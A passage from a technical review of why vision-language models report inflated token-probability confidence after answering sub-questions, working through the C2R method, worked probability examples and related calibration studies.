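| Cleaning video | 0.60 (right) | 0.46, 0.46, 0.48, 0.47, 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 (wrong) |
| Average of the two | 0.57 | | 0.57 | 0.725 |

Across the two questions, the candidates' average confidence equaled that of the base answer. Picking the candidate with the highest confidence raised the mean by about 0.155. This shows that the effect is not limited to invented numbers, but two examples chosen to explain a method are not reliable evidence about thousands of questions.

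Jang and colleagues named the inflation of confidence in wrong answers, but none of the candidate scores they print is an example of it. Seven of the ten candidates were wrong, and all seven scored below the base answer to the same question. The only candidates that gained confidence were two of the right ones.

The number of candidates offers a simple test. If picking the highest score causes the whole rise, the rise should grow with the number of candidates. If the added text raises every score equally, the number should make no difference. With the normal distribution from above, the predictions are:

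| Candidates per question | Rise if selection is the only cause | Rise if added text is the only cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Jang and colleagues ran C2R with one, two, four and eight candidates on three benchmarks, but they report only accuracy. The mean confidence from the same runs would do much to settle the matter.

The score is inflated whatever the cause, and a wrong answer at 0.80 is just as likely to slip past review if the software got that score by discarding three lower ones. But the remedy depends on the cause. Keeping a random candidate or averaging the four scores removes the effect of selection without changing the model or the sub-questions.

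### The base answer in the prompt

Besides the sub-questions, C2R adds the base answer to the prompt for each candidate and tells the model to refer to it. The prompt also states the main question twice. The formula that Jang and colleagues give for a candidate includes only the image or video, the main question and the chosen pair, so readers can easily miss the base answer unless they read the prompt in the appendix.

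In the example of the man at the curb, the model would read that the previous answer was B, a taxi, before choosing again. If the score for "taxi" rose from 0.45 to 0.80, some of the rise may come from that reminder rather than from the airport terminal or the suitcase.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested the effect of such a reminder directly. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a larger relative of one of the models in the C2R study, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". The second prompt also included advice attributed to another language model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced with "xx". The researchers computed confidence from the probabilities of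 the two options and adjusted it to match accuracy as closely as possible.

Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21, after accounting for the effects of the advice. The clearest comparison is between the conditions without advice, because the second prompt there contained no new information about the city. Confidence stayed almost exactly at the appropriate level when the first answer was hidden. When it was visible, the model's confidence was 0.21 too high and it never changed its answer.

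Copying the displayed answer does not seem to explain this. In a separate experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model to choose the even number from a pair, a task so easy that it always got it right. When they displayed the wrong number as its earlier answer, it switched away in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its real answer. The model must have processed the question again as well as the displayed answer.

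A reminder alone can therefore raise token-probability confidence by nearly twice the 0.11 increase in the C2R study. The reminder in C2R may have a weaker effect, though, because it quotes the first answer inside a new instruction, whereas Kumaran and colleagues put that answer in the model's own earlier turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the same answer received a higher self-check probability in the model's turn than in the user's message.

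The cleaning example also suggests the effect has limits. All five candidates differed from the base answer, which was right. A reminder should raise a refined answer's score only when it agrees with the base answer, and should lower the score when they disagree. Separate averages for these two groups would be informative even without a new experiment.

### An untested explanation, and how to test it

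Jang and colleagues hypothesize that the model overestimates information that may be incorrect and then reasons from it, but they do not test this. They also conclude that sub-questions tend to inflate confidence whether or not they are relevant, but they report no confidence scores comparing relevant sub-questions with irrelevant ones.

An experiment could change one part of the procedure at a time:

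| Possible cause | Control run | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the highest score | Keep one candidate at random | The rise disappears |
| Base answer in the prompt | Leave it out | The rise shrinks where base and refined answers agree |
| More text of any kind | Use sub-questions and sub-answers from an unrelated question | The rise remains |
| Too much trust in doubtful sub-answers | Swap correct sub-answers for incorrect ones | Confidence stays high as accuracy falls |
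| Skipping confident base answers | Run the sub-questions on every question | The rise shrinks |
| Shorter replies | Score only the option's letter | The rise shrinks |

For the unrelated text, a researcher could add "What is kibble?" and its answer to the photograph of the man at the curb. The borrowed text should be about as long as the original, so that length doesn't change along with relevance. Another run should keep the base answer and the repeated question but omit the sub-questions, to show how much the rest of the prompt contributes.

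It would be best to test these changes in combination, because their effects may not add up. Showing or hiding the base answer, with relevant, unrelated or no sub-questions, makes six prompts per question. Kumaran and colleagues found that agreeing advice raised confidence by 0.17 when the first answer was hidden but by only 0.01 when it was visible. They attribute the difference to scores that were already mostly above 0.9. If sub-questions and the base answer both push scores towards 1, removing either one may change little, and a researcher who only removed them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

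To check whether C2R uses visual information, Jang and colleagues removed the images and videos and measured accuracy again. Without images, Qwen2.5-VL got 38.9% of MMMU questions right, and C2R added 2.1 points, slightly more than the 1.7 it added with them. They again report only accuracy, but the change in confidence would also be informative. A sub-answer about an image that the model has not received cannot be evidence of what the image shows. If confidence rose as much on such questions as on the others, that would suggest that the model responds more to the presence of an answer than to its content.

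### Evidence from retrieved documents

Researchers have run similar controls on retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up documents and adds them to a model's prompt. In these experiments, irrelevant text generally did not raise confidence, although the documents differ from sub-answers because the model did not write them.

*URAG* (2026) added ten randomly chosen irrelevant documents to the ten the software had retrieved. On two of three tasks, most of the systems became less accurate and less certain. Results on the third task hardly changed, which the paper attributes to the model already performing well on it without documents.

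An older experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), tested Llama 2 70B on medical exam questions and reported the average probability of the option it chose, separately for right and wrong answers. Without documents, the average was 0.42 for right answers and 0.38 for wrong ones. With a document supporting the correct answer placed before the question, the averages rose to 0.54 and 0.41. With three other documents instead, they were 0.41 and 0.38. The supporting document raised confidence mainly in right answers, and the other documents had almost no effect. The small rise for wrong answers could be because the model got different questions wrong.

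Relevant text does not always raise confidence either. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) compares the average log-probability of answer tokens with and without relevant documents, using only questions a model answered correctly both times. It reports a significant rise in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, including all three models on StrategyQA. It found no significant rise for any of the three models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

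These results make it less likely that C2R raises confidence simply by making the prompt longer. They are compatible with the explanation that Jang and colleagues propose, since a sub-answer, unlike a random document, can look relevant and still be false. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) compares token-level uncertainty with no context, correct context and misleading context, and groups questions by whether the context changed a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Replacing those contexts with correct and incorrect sub-answers would test Jang and colleagues' explanation fairly directly.

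### Replications and newer models

The 0.11 finding appears to have no published replication as of December 2026. The conference's page for the paper has a PDF and a checklist but no code or data, so others cannot simply recompute the averages for wrong answers. Jang and colleagues used a bootstrap test to check whether C2R's accuracy gains could be due to chance, but reported no such test for the change in confidence.

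The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long reasoning trace before it answers. The score assumes that more confident answers are more likely to be correct, which is doubtful for newer models. In the reasoning models covered by *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, correctness accounted for at most 3% of the variation in token-probability confidence after allowing for other factors, and typically for less than 1%. Some of the models did not provide usable token probabilities. Picking the most confident of four candidates does little to identify the correct one if confidence is so weakly related to correctness.

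*Beyond Calibration* (2026), the nearest recent comparison, examines 200 wrong answers from several models and compares the models' confidence before and after solving each problem. Confidence generally fell, which is the opposite of confidence inflation. The size of the change varied widely, and it did not differ significantly among errors caused by missing knowledge, invented facts or faulty reasoning. However, the first score in that study is a forecast made before the model answers, whereas C2R starts from the score of a finished answer. A model could become less confident while solving a problem and still become more confident in its answer after reading its own sub-answers.

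## Why can an intermediate answer make a wrong final answer look certain?

If a model guesses at a sub-answer, writes it down and then treats it as true, its confidence in the final answer no longer includes the chance that the guess was wrong. Jang and colleagues suspected something like this. A short calculation shows that it can make wrong answers look certain even if all the model's probabilities are sound.

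Take the man at the curb again, but let the sign above his head be blurred, and let a taxi and a bus be the only options. Going by the photograph, the model gives a probability of 0.6 that the sign marks a taxi rank and 0.4 that it marks a bus stop. At a taxi rank, the man is waiting for a taxi with probability 0.95. At a bus stop, that probability is only 0.10, and he is waiting for a bus with probability 0.90. The model's full confidence in "taxi" is an average over both readings of the sign, weighted by how likely each one is:

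0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61

In general,

P(answer) = Σ P(sub-answer) × P(answer | sub-answer)

where the sum covers every possible sub-answer, and all the probabilities also depend on the question and the image. This is the law of total probability. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, define a model's confidence by the same sum, with whole reasoning traces in place of sub-answers. A trace can be hundreds of tokens long, so there are far too many possible traces to add up.

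A model that splits the question writes down only one answer about the sign. If it writes "a taxi rank", those words become part of its input, and it gives "taxi" 0.95. If it writes "a bus stop", it gives "bus" 0.90. Suppose it draws the sub-answer at random, according to the probabilities. Its mean reported confidence is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.93

The draw reveals nothing about the sign, though. Across many photographs like this one, the man is waiting for a taxi 61% of the time, whatever the model happened to write. The model answers "taxi" in 60% of cases and is right in 61% of those. It answers "bus" in the other 40% and is right in 39% of those:

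0.6 × 0.61 + 0.4 × 0.39 = 0.52

Splitting the question raised confidence from 0.61 to 0.93 and lowered accuracy from 61% to 52%. Wrong answers now have a mean confidence of 0.92, almost as high as the 0.94 for right ones.

A model that always picks the most likely token, as in Jang and colleagues' study, will tend to write the more likely sub-answer every time. If it does, it always answers "taxi" with a confidence of 0.95 but is right 61% of the time, the same accuracy as without the sub-question.

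In this example, the sub-answer leaves the final answer open. This differs from what Welch and colleagues call implicit answer conditioning, where the reasoning trace already points to a final answer.

### When a rise is justified

The rise from 0.61 to 0.93 is consistent with the laws of probability because the two numbers are averages of different things. The probability of "taxi" is 0.95 in 60% of cases and 0.10 in the other 40%, so its average is still 0.61. A coherent reasoner, one whose probabilities obey those laws, can never expect its probability for a fixed answer to rise on average. If it expected new information to favour "taxi", it should already have given "taxi" a higher probability. The 0.93 is the average probability of whichever answer is more likely, which is "taxi" after one sub-answer and "bus" after the other. That average can rise, and it should when the sub-answer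 provides real information.

Suppose someone at the curb tells the model what the sign marks. The model still reports a confidence of 0.95 or 0.90, with a mean of 0.93, but now it is right 93% of the time.

Most sub-answers about an image are probably more reliable than a guess but not certain. Suppose the model enlarges the photograph and gets a new reading of the sign that is right 80% of the time, whichever sign it is. If the model allowed for errors in the reading, its mean confidence would be 0.76, matching its accuracy of 76%. But its confidence is still 0.93 if it treats the reading as certain. That is a rise of 0.32, when the new information justifies a rise of only 0.15.

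| Source of the sub-answer | Mean reported confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No sub-answer | 0.61 | 61% |
| Random draw from the model's own probabilities | 0.93 | 52% |
| Always the likelier one | 0.95 | 61% |
| Closer look that is right 80% of the time | 0.93 | 76% |
| The truth | 0.93 | 93% |

The confidence scores are nearly the same in the last four rows, so only the accuracy can show whether a rise in confidence is justified.

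Khan and colleagues measured how much the source of a sub-answer matters. They gave two BLIP-2 models 22,000 questions about images, with sub-questions written by people, and varied where the sub-answers came from. They also tested the language part of each model on its own, without the image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Added to the question | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller, no image | Larger, no image |
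|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0 | 79.1 | 57.4 | 63.8 |
| Sub-question only | 83.3 | 84.1 | 64.8 | 75.2 |
| Sub-question and the model's own answer | 84.0 | 83.9 | 62.1 | 68.0 |
| Sub-question and a human answer | 88.6 | 89.8 | 72.0 | 81.5 |

Human answers to the sub-questions raised accuracy by more than five points over the sub-questions alone. The models' own answers added almost nothing, so most of the benefit in that row came from the human-written sub-question. Without the image, a model can only guess at the sub-answer, and its guesses lowered accuracy by 2.7 and 7.2 points compared with the sub-question alone. These guesses resemble the random draw in the example, although Khan and colleagues did not measure confidence here.

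A rise in confidence can also be justified without looking at the image again, because a direct answer may not use everything the model knows. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly to the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "Paris" can combine two facts it learned separately.

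They proved that, for a simple chain of variables, going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than answering directly when the two ends never appeared together in training. Small models they trained on artificial data showed the same benefit. In such cases the direct answer's confidence was already unreliable, and a higher confidence may be more accurate. However, the proof and the experiments both average over possible intermediate values, and the experiments used ten samples per estimate, so they do not show that confidence is reliable after a single sample.

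People also tend to settle on one interpretation and ignore the rest. Qiu, Luu and Stocker (2020), in *Benefits of Commitment in Hierarchical Inference*, simulated this for tasks such as judging a quantity that belongs to one of two categories. Averaging over both categories gave smaller errors overall, but committing to the more likely category did better where that choice was usually right (at least 81% of the time in one simulation). Committing to a sub-answer can therefore be reasonable, but the reasoner still has to lower its confidence to allow for the chance that the sub-answer is wrong.

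### The model's own words as evidence

One reason a model might treat its own guess as a fact is that it learned from text by people who often had information it lacks. Someone who writes "the sign marks a taxi rank" has probably seen the sign, so in the training data that sentence is good evidence of a taxi rank. When the model writes the same sentence as a guess, it may still treat it as good evidence.

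Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work through a minimal case. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without knowing, so it picks a box at random. In everything it learned from, the chosen box contained the prize, so after choosing box 1 it computes

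P(prize in box 1 | chose box 1) = 1

although the right probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's output as an intervention, written "do", instead of as an observation. An intervention can affect what happens next, but it is no evidence about where the prize already was:

P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = 1/2

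By the same rule, a model that has sampled the sub-answer "a taxi rank" at random should keep its confidence in "taxi" at 0.61. The two calculations agree if the model can read the sub-answer clearly from the image, so a sub-answer of that kind doesn't inflate confidence.

The delusion also appears in an experiment in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024). A model learned a padlock game from records of experts who knew the code, then had to play without knowing it. It entered a wrong code and carried on as if it had solved the game. Further training on its own games reduced the problem. Current reasoning models also train on their own output, so they may be less prone to this error, but a padlock game is weak evidence about them.

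### Doubt over several steps

Each candidate answer in Jang and colleagues' method depends on two sub-answers. Suppose each is right with probability 0.8 and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Suppose also that the final answer is right 95% of the time when both are right, and that otherwise the model is in effect guessing among four options. Its accuracy is then

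0.64 × 0.95 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.70

If the model treats both sub-answers as true, its reported confidence is 0.95. With five sub-answers that all have to be right, accuracy falls to 48%, but the reported confidence is still 0.95.

If two sub-answers are each 80% reliable and both go wrong only when the model misreads the same sign, they are right together 80% of the time, so the second adds no further doubt. Sub-answers can even reduce doubt if one is a check on the other. Two independent answers to the same yes-or-no question, each 80% reliable, are right 94% of the time when they agree, provided yes and no were equally likely at the start. One model's answers about the same image are rarely that independent.

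*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) treats inherited doubt more formally, splitting the uncertainty at each step into a part that comes from the earlier steps and a part that remains once those steps are fixed. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two options and 0 for certainty. In the example of the blurred sign, the choice between taxi and bus has an entropy of 0.96 bits. After the model writes a sub-answer, only 0.36 bits remain on average. More than 60% of the uncertainty therefore came from doubt about the sign, and a score computed from the final answer's tokens omits it.

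Duan and colleagues estimated the inherited uncertainty by sampling ten runs per question and ten alternatives at each step. After the first few steps, it made up most of the total uncertainty. On tasks where a model operates a computer, leaving it out of the measure lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07 in all five models, so it helps to identify mistakes. The full measure's gain over existing methods was smaller. On StrategyQA, it averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative.

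A simpler method is to multiply the final answer's probability by the probabilities of the sub-answers. For "taxi" this gives 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, slightly less than 0.61 because it leaves out the chance that the man is waiting for a taxi at a bus stop. But in real text the product includes the probability of every word, including words unrelated to the answer. When Li and colleagues tested the probability of the whole response in nine small models on two sets of math problems, its expected calibration error was 0.50, because the product shrinks as the text gets longer.

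Their results also show what happens when a score includes more than one trace. They compared the probability of the answer after a single trace with an average over five sampled answers:

| Test | Calibration error, one trace | Calibration error, average of five |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, basic math | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| MATH, advanced math | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| BBH, mixed reasoning | 0.38 | 0.32 |

This fits the averaging argument, and agreement between samples approximates the same sum. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) also focuses on uncertainty about the answer across many reasoning paths. But Li and colleagues balanced their data so that half the answers were wrong, which makes a model that is usually right look more overconfident than it is. The remaining errors are also large, especially on BBH. Averaging helps only if the model sometimes samples a different sub-answer. If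 it misreads the sign the same way every time, all five samples contain the same mistake.

### Do models' probabilities add up?

The averaging argument assumes that a model's direct confidence matches the weighted average over sub-answers. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested this assumption in seven recent models. Each model read some records, such as an inspection log for a machine with three possible faults. In separate conversations, it stated the probability of an outcome, the probability of each fault, and the probability of the outcome given each fault.

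GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly coherent. Their direct answers differed from their own weighted averages by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. All seven models were nearly exact on simple problems that stated every number, but some were inconsistent on claims with several linked parts, even when they had every number. The differences were largest when the evidence for such claims was given in words such as "usually". There, the average difference for Claude Haiku 5.5 was as large as that between 50% and 69%. More reasoning did not help. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

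The best current models can therefore do the averaging, at least for stated probabilities. But Potash's prompts never presented one of the model's own guesses as a fact, and that is where the inflation would arise. A follow-up could take the fault the model rates most likely, add it to the prompt as the model's earlier answer, and ask for the outcome again. A coherent model that recognized the answer as its own guess would give the same probability as before.

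The weighted average is not always the better estimate, either. When it differed widely from the direct answer, the average was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answers had smaller errors.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested the rule that a coherent reasoner cannot expect its probability for a fixed answer to rise. They had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported a given claim at each step. He and colleagues then fitted a line:

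change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

For a coherent reasoner, M should be zero. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt, so beliefs that started high tended to gain more than those that started low. M averaged 0.10 for contested opinions and 0.04 for forecasts. At 0.10, a belief of 0.9 gains 0.04 more per step than a belief of 0.5. Random errors in the ratings would push M below zero, so they do not explain the positive values. In forecasting, larger departures from zero were associated with worse Brier scores, but He and colleagues did not find this link for conference papers.

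Models that always write the likelier sub-answer would be expected to have a positive M. In the blurred-sign example, such a model's confidence in "taxi" rises from 0.61 to 0.95 every time, so the direction of the change is predictable from the starting point. Passing this test does not rule out confidence inflation, because a model that draws its sub-answers at random would pass, with its average for "taxi" staying at 0.61, yet its reported confidence would still be far too high.

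### The commitment model

In the averaging argument, confidence jumps when the model writes a sub-answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) instead proposes that confidence climbs gradually as the reasoning gets longer. In the paper's commitment model, a language model first draws a hypothesis about the answer, then writes its reasoning one token at a time, with each token depending on the hypothesis and the text so far. Finally, it gives its answer and its confidence.

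Hiremath and Hiremath assume that the growing text makes further support for the hypothesis more likely, and that confidence rises with the share of supporting text. The hypothesis never changes, so if it is right 60% of the time, accuracy stays at 60% however long the model reasons, while confidence might rise from 0.70 to 0.95. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the proof does little to show that real models behave this way. They acknowledge that real models can revise an early hypothesis.

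They expected some reasoning to improve calibration by correcting careless mistakes, and more reasoning to worsen it as the model became committed, so that calibration error would follow a U-shape. To test this, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer 47 trick questions under four prompts, ranging from no reasoning to exhaustive reasoning, and to give its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. Only 42% of the replies in the whole experiment were usable.

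| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 0.49 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73% | 0.25 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65% | 0.34 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 74% | 0.25 | 0.015 |

The reported calibration error roughly follows an inverted U. The gap between confidence and accuracy was largest without reasoning and half as large with heavy reasoning. Mean confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.98, while accuracy rose by 28 percentage points. If the usable replies covered the same questions each time, reasoning must have corrected more than half of the wrong answers, which is hard to reconcile with a hypothesis that never changes.

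The calibration errors are also impossible if they cover the same answers as the other columns. Expected calibration error averages absolute differences, so it cannot be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. For the prompt without reasoning, it would have to be at least 0.49, but the reported value is 0.044. The shape of the curve is therefore not evidence for or against the model. Hiremath and Hiremath also list eleven wrong answers that the model gave with a confidence of 1.0, ten of them from the prompt without reasoning.

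## What do experiments on step-by-step reasoning reveal about the cause?

Language models tend to give their wrong answers higher token probabilities when they reason step by step than when they answer directly. The experiments that found this let models reason freely instead of giving them explicit sub-questions, so they bear on the cause of Jang and colleagues' result only by analogy. But they have the advantage of analyzing right and wrong answers separately, and one also tests how the scores change when the reasoning is altered.

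### Seven language models on MMLU

Fu and colleagues first posted their comparison of direct and reasoned answers in January 2025. They tested two Llama models, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Yi 1.5 9B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on more than 15,000 MMLU questions in 57 subjects. For both kinds of answer, they measured confidence as the probability of the letter the model chose. They released their data and scripts in February 2026, while the paper was in press at *IEEE Intelligent Systems*.

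Fu and colleagues' design avoids several problems that make Jang and colleagues' 0.11 rise hard to interpret. They took one reasoned answer per question instead of the most confident of four, and they did not show the model an earlier answer. The confidence score covered only the answer letter, so the length of the reply could not affect it. Confidence still rose in all seven models.

Accuracy also rose, which would raise average confidence but cannot explain the whole increase. Confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, and calibration got worse even on questions where both prompts led to the same option. Across all questions, however, calibration error fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, probably because reasoning corrected enough of their mistakes to outweigh the extra confidence in the rest.

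The larger rise for wrong answers could occur even if reasoning affects the odds of right and wrong answers equally, because the probabilities of right answers start closer to 1 and have less room to rise. Suppose reasoning multiplies the odds of the chosen answer, p / (1 − p), by four whether it is right or wrong. A right answer with a probability of 0.90 has odds of 9, which become 36, so its probability rises by 0.07 to 0.97. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which become 6, so its probability rises by 0.26 to 0.86.

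Confidence rose in nearly every subject, with the largest increases mostly in the sciences. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning made little difference to accuracy and often lowered it, but confidence in wrong answers still rose considerably. Confidence also rose on questions that the models got wrong both with and without reasoning, though less than on questions where reasoning corrected the answer.

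One of the paper's examples is much like a question with two sub-questions. The model has to judge whether the main character in each of two scenarios does something clearly wrong, and each option gives a pair of verdicts. In the first scenario, the character tells a two-year-old to get out and never come back, and in the second, the character spends the grocery money on cannabis. The model writes that the first is not wrong and the second is. Only option C matches these verdicts, so the letter C is easy to predict from what the model has written, even though the first verdict is a mistake.

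However, a model's reasoning does not always determine its answer. In another example, the model must identify which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It writes that all four are symptoms but still picks the correct option.

Fu and colleagues compare the rise in confidence with a finding from psychology that people become more confident in an answer when they explain it ("explaining is believing"). *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) mentions a related result, that people report more confidence when they have more time to think, even if their answers stay the same. Fu and colleagues did not measure how similar models and people are, so the comparison does not show what causes the effect in models.

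### Ranking in vision-language models

Welch and colleagues tested whether scores still separate right answers from wrong ones after a model has reasoned about an image. They ran Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Qwen3-VL 32B with and without a prompt to think step by step. They also compared Qwen3-VL 8B with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason. They used the benchmarks OK-VQA, MMMU-Pro-Vision, MathVista (math problems with images) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (identifying cat and dog breeds). They included the pet images as a control because they expected reasoning to help little there.

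The table shows results for the 8B Qwen models. Each cell gives the figures for direct answers, prompted reasoning and the reasoning-trained version, in that order. The last three columns are prediction rejection ratios, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement is based on ten runs, and answer-token probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

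| Benchmark | Accuracy, % | Answer-token probability | Self-check probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3 / 76.2 / 77.2 | 0.71 / 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.71 / 0.31 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.26 / 0.22 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9 / 52.1 / 56.0 | 0.53 / 0.24 / 0.11 | 0.47 / 0.44 / 0.19 | 0.44 / 0.48 / 0.50 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1 / 46.0 / 56.6 | 0.45 / 0.12 / 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.43 / 0.46 |
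| MathVista | 63.6 / 70.4 / 80.3 | 0.43 / 0.22 / 0.01 | 0.47 / 0.56 / 0.29 | 0.35 / 0.68 / 0.77 |

Prompted reasoning lowered the ratio for answer-token probability in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks. Accuracy rose in nine combinations and fell in seven, so the ranking got worse whether or not reasoning improved accuracy. In one case, reasoning raised the 32B Qwen model's accuracy on pet breeds from 82.2% to 86.4% but lowered the ratio from 0.64 to 0.01, which made the scores almost useless for finding the remaining mistakes.

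The reasoning-trained model usually lost even more. On MathVista it got 80.3% of answers right, but its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The loss was much smaller on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where one measure, the average log-probability of ten sampled answers, ranked answers better than it did for the model without reasoning.

Answer-token probability also became less well calibrated in 13 of the 16 combinations. For InternVL3 on MathVista, calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200, while accuracy changed by no more than about a point. Welch and colleagues grouped the questions by whether the answer was right before and after reasoning. Token-based scores tended to rise in every group, including the one where the answer was wrong both times.

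Agreement between ten traces did much better. Its ratio rose in 12 of the 16 combinations, and its calibration error fell in all 16. This fits the averaging argument, since doubt that isn't visible in a single trace can show up as disagreement between ten. The ratio fell only on pet breeds, once for each model. Perhaps each model misidentified some breeds the same way in every run, so its traces agreed on a wrong answer.

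### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues attribute the loss of ranking quality to implicit answer conditioning. As a reasoning trace moves towards a conclusion, the final answer becomes easy to predict from the text, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the trace for the man at the curb ends with "so he has just landed and needs someone to drive him into town". "Taxi" is now a likely next word, although the model has not considered the bus stop sign. For a fixed answer, Welch and colleagues write the change in its score s as

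Δs = s(answer | input, trace) − s(answer | input)

If their explanation is correct, Δs should be positive on average and about the same for right and wrong answers.

They tested this with traces that the 8B Qwen model wrote for MathVista. At successive points in each trace, they computed the probability the model would assign to its eventual answer if it had to answer at that point. This probability rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers.

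That doesn't contradict the larger rise for wrong answers that Fu and colleagues found. They compared two scores that could belong to different options, whereas Welch and colleagues followed the probability of a single answer. When reasoning corrects a mistake, the right answer may start from a very low probability, so its rise is large by Welch and colleagues' measure.

For ranking to get worse when right and wrong answers gain the same confidence on average, the rise must also vary between answers for reasons that have little to do with whether they are right. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the order unchanged. Suppose right answers start at 0.60 and wrong ones at 0.45, and the trace adds either 0.05 or 0.35 with equal chance. Both groups gain 0.20 on average. Right answers end up at 0.65 or 0.95 and wrong ones at 0.50 or 0.80, so a wrong answer outranks a right one in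 a quarter of pairs, and AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. Scores crowding near 1 can make the loss worse.

How often a trace mentions the answer could be one source of such variation. When the 32B Qwen model answered OK-VQA questions, it gave higher probabilities to answers that appeared more often in its traces, even among wrong answers. Across the benchmarks and models, token-based scores were positively correlated with the number of mentions, whereas agreement and the self-check showed almost no correlation.

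Longer traces, by contrast, were associated with lower confidence, even after Welch and colleagues controlled for whether the answer was right. They conclude that length does not drive the inflation. But models tend to write more about harder questions, and correctness is only a rough measure of difficulty, so the result does not show how extra text would affect confidence on the same question. Even short traces can damage the ranking of answers by confidence. The 8B Qwen model's traces on OK-VQA averaged 49 tokens, and its rejection ratio still fell by more than half.

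### Masking the answer

Mentions and confidence could also be correlated because an easy question may lead a model both to name its answer repeatedly and to be confident in it. To test this, Welch and colleagues edited the traces of the 8B Qwen model. They replaced every exact mention of the final answer in the trace with a mask marker, left the final answer unchanged, and recomputed its probability. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The test covers only questions whose traces mention the final answer, and OK-VQA had 3,900 of these.

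| Rejection ratio for answer-token probability | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer in the reasoning trace closed 94% of the gap between reasoning and direct answering, while random masking closed 19%. This is the strongest evidence for implicit answer conditioning, because the question, the answer and most of the trace stayed the same.

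On MathVista, masking the answer closed only 21% of the gap. But random masking made the ranking worse there, possibly because it removed parts of the calculation, as Welch and colleagues suggest. If masking the answer did similar damage, it is fairer to compare the two masked versions with each other. They differ by 0.27 on OK-VQA and 0.23 on MathVista, so hiding the answer may have a similar effect on both. The damage may not be equal, though, because a numerical answer may also appear in the steps that lead to it.

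Masking exact mentions of the answer also leaves in place any text that implies it. If the model's answer is "taxi", the trace can still include a sentence about the man needing someone to drive him into town. In the example with the toddler and the grocery money, the letter C never appears in the trace, but it is the only option consistent with the two verdicts.

The masking results show how well the confidence scores rank answers, but not how high the scores are. Naming the answer made the scores clearly less informative on OK-VQA, but we don't know how much of the rise in confidence it caused.

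In a related experiment on how models choose answers, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave two small models reasoning traces that ended with an explicit answer, and varied whether the reasoning and the answer were correct. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, was right 35% of the time when the reasoning was correct but the final answer line was wrong, and 99% of the time when the reasoning was corrupted but the final answer line was correct. The result shows that small models readily follow an answer they have just read, although a final line stating the answer is a much stronger cue than a mention in passing.

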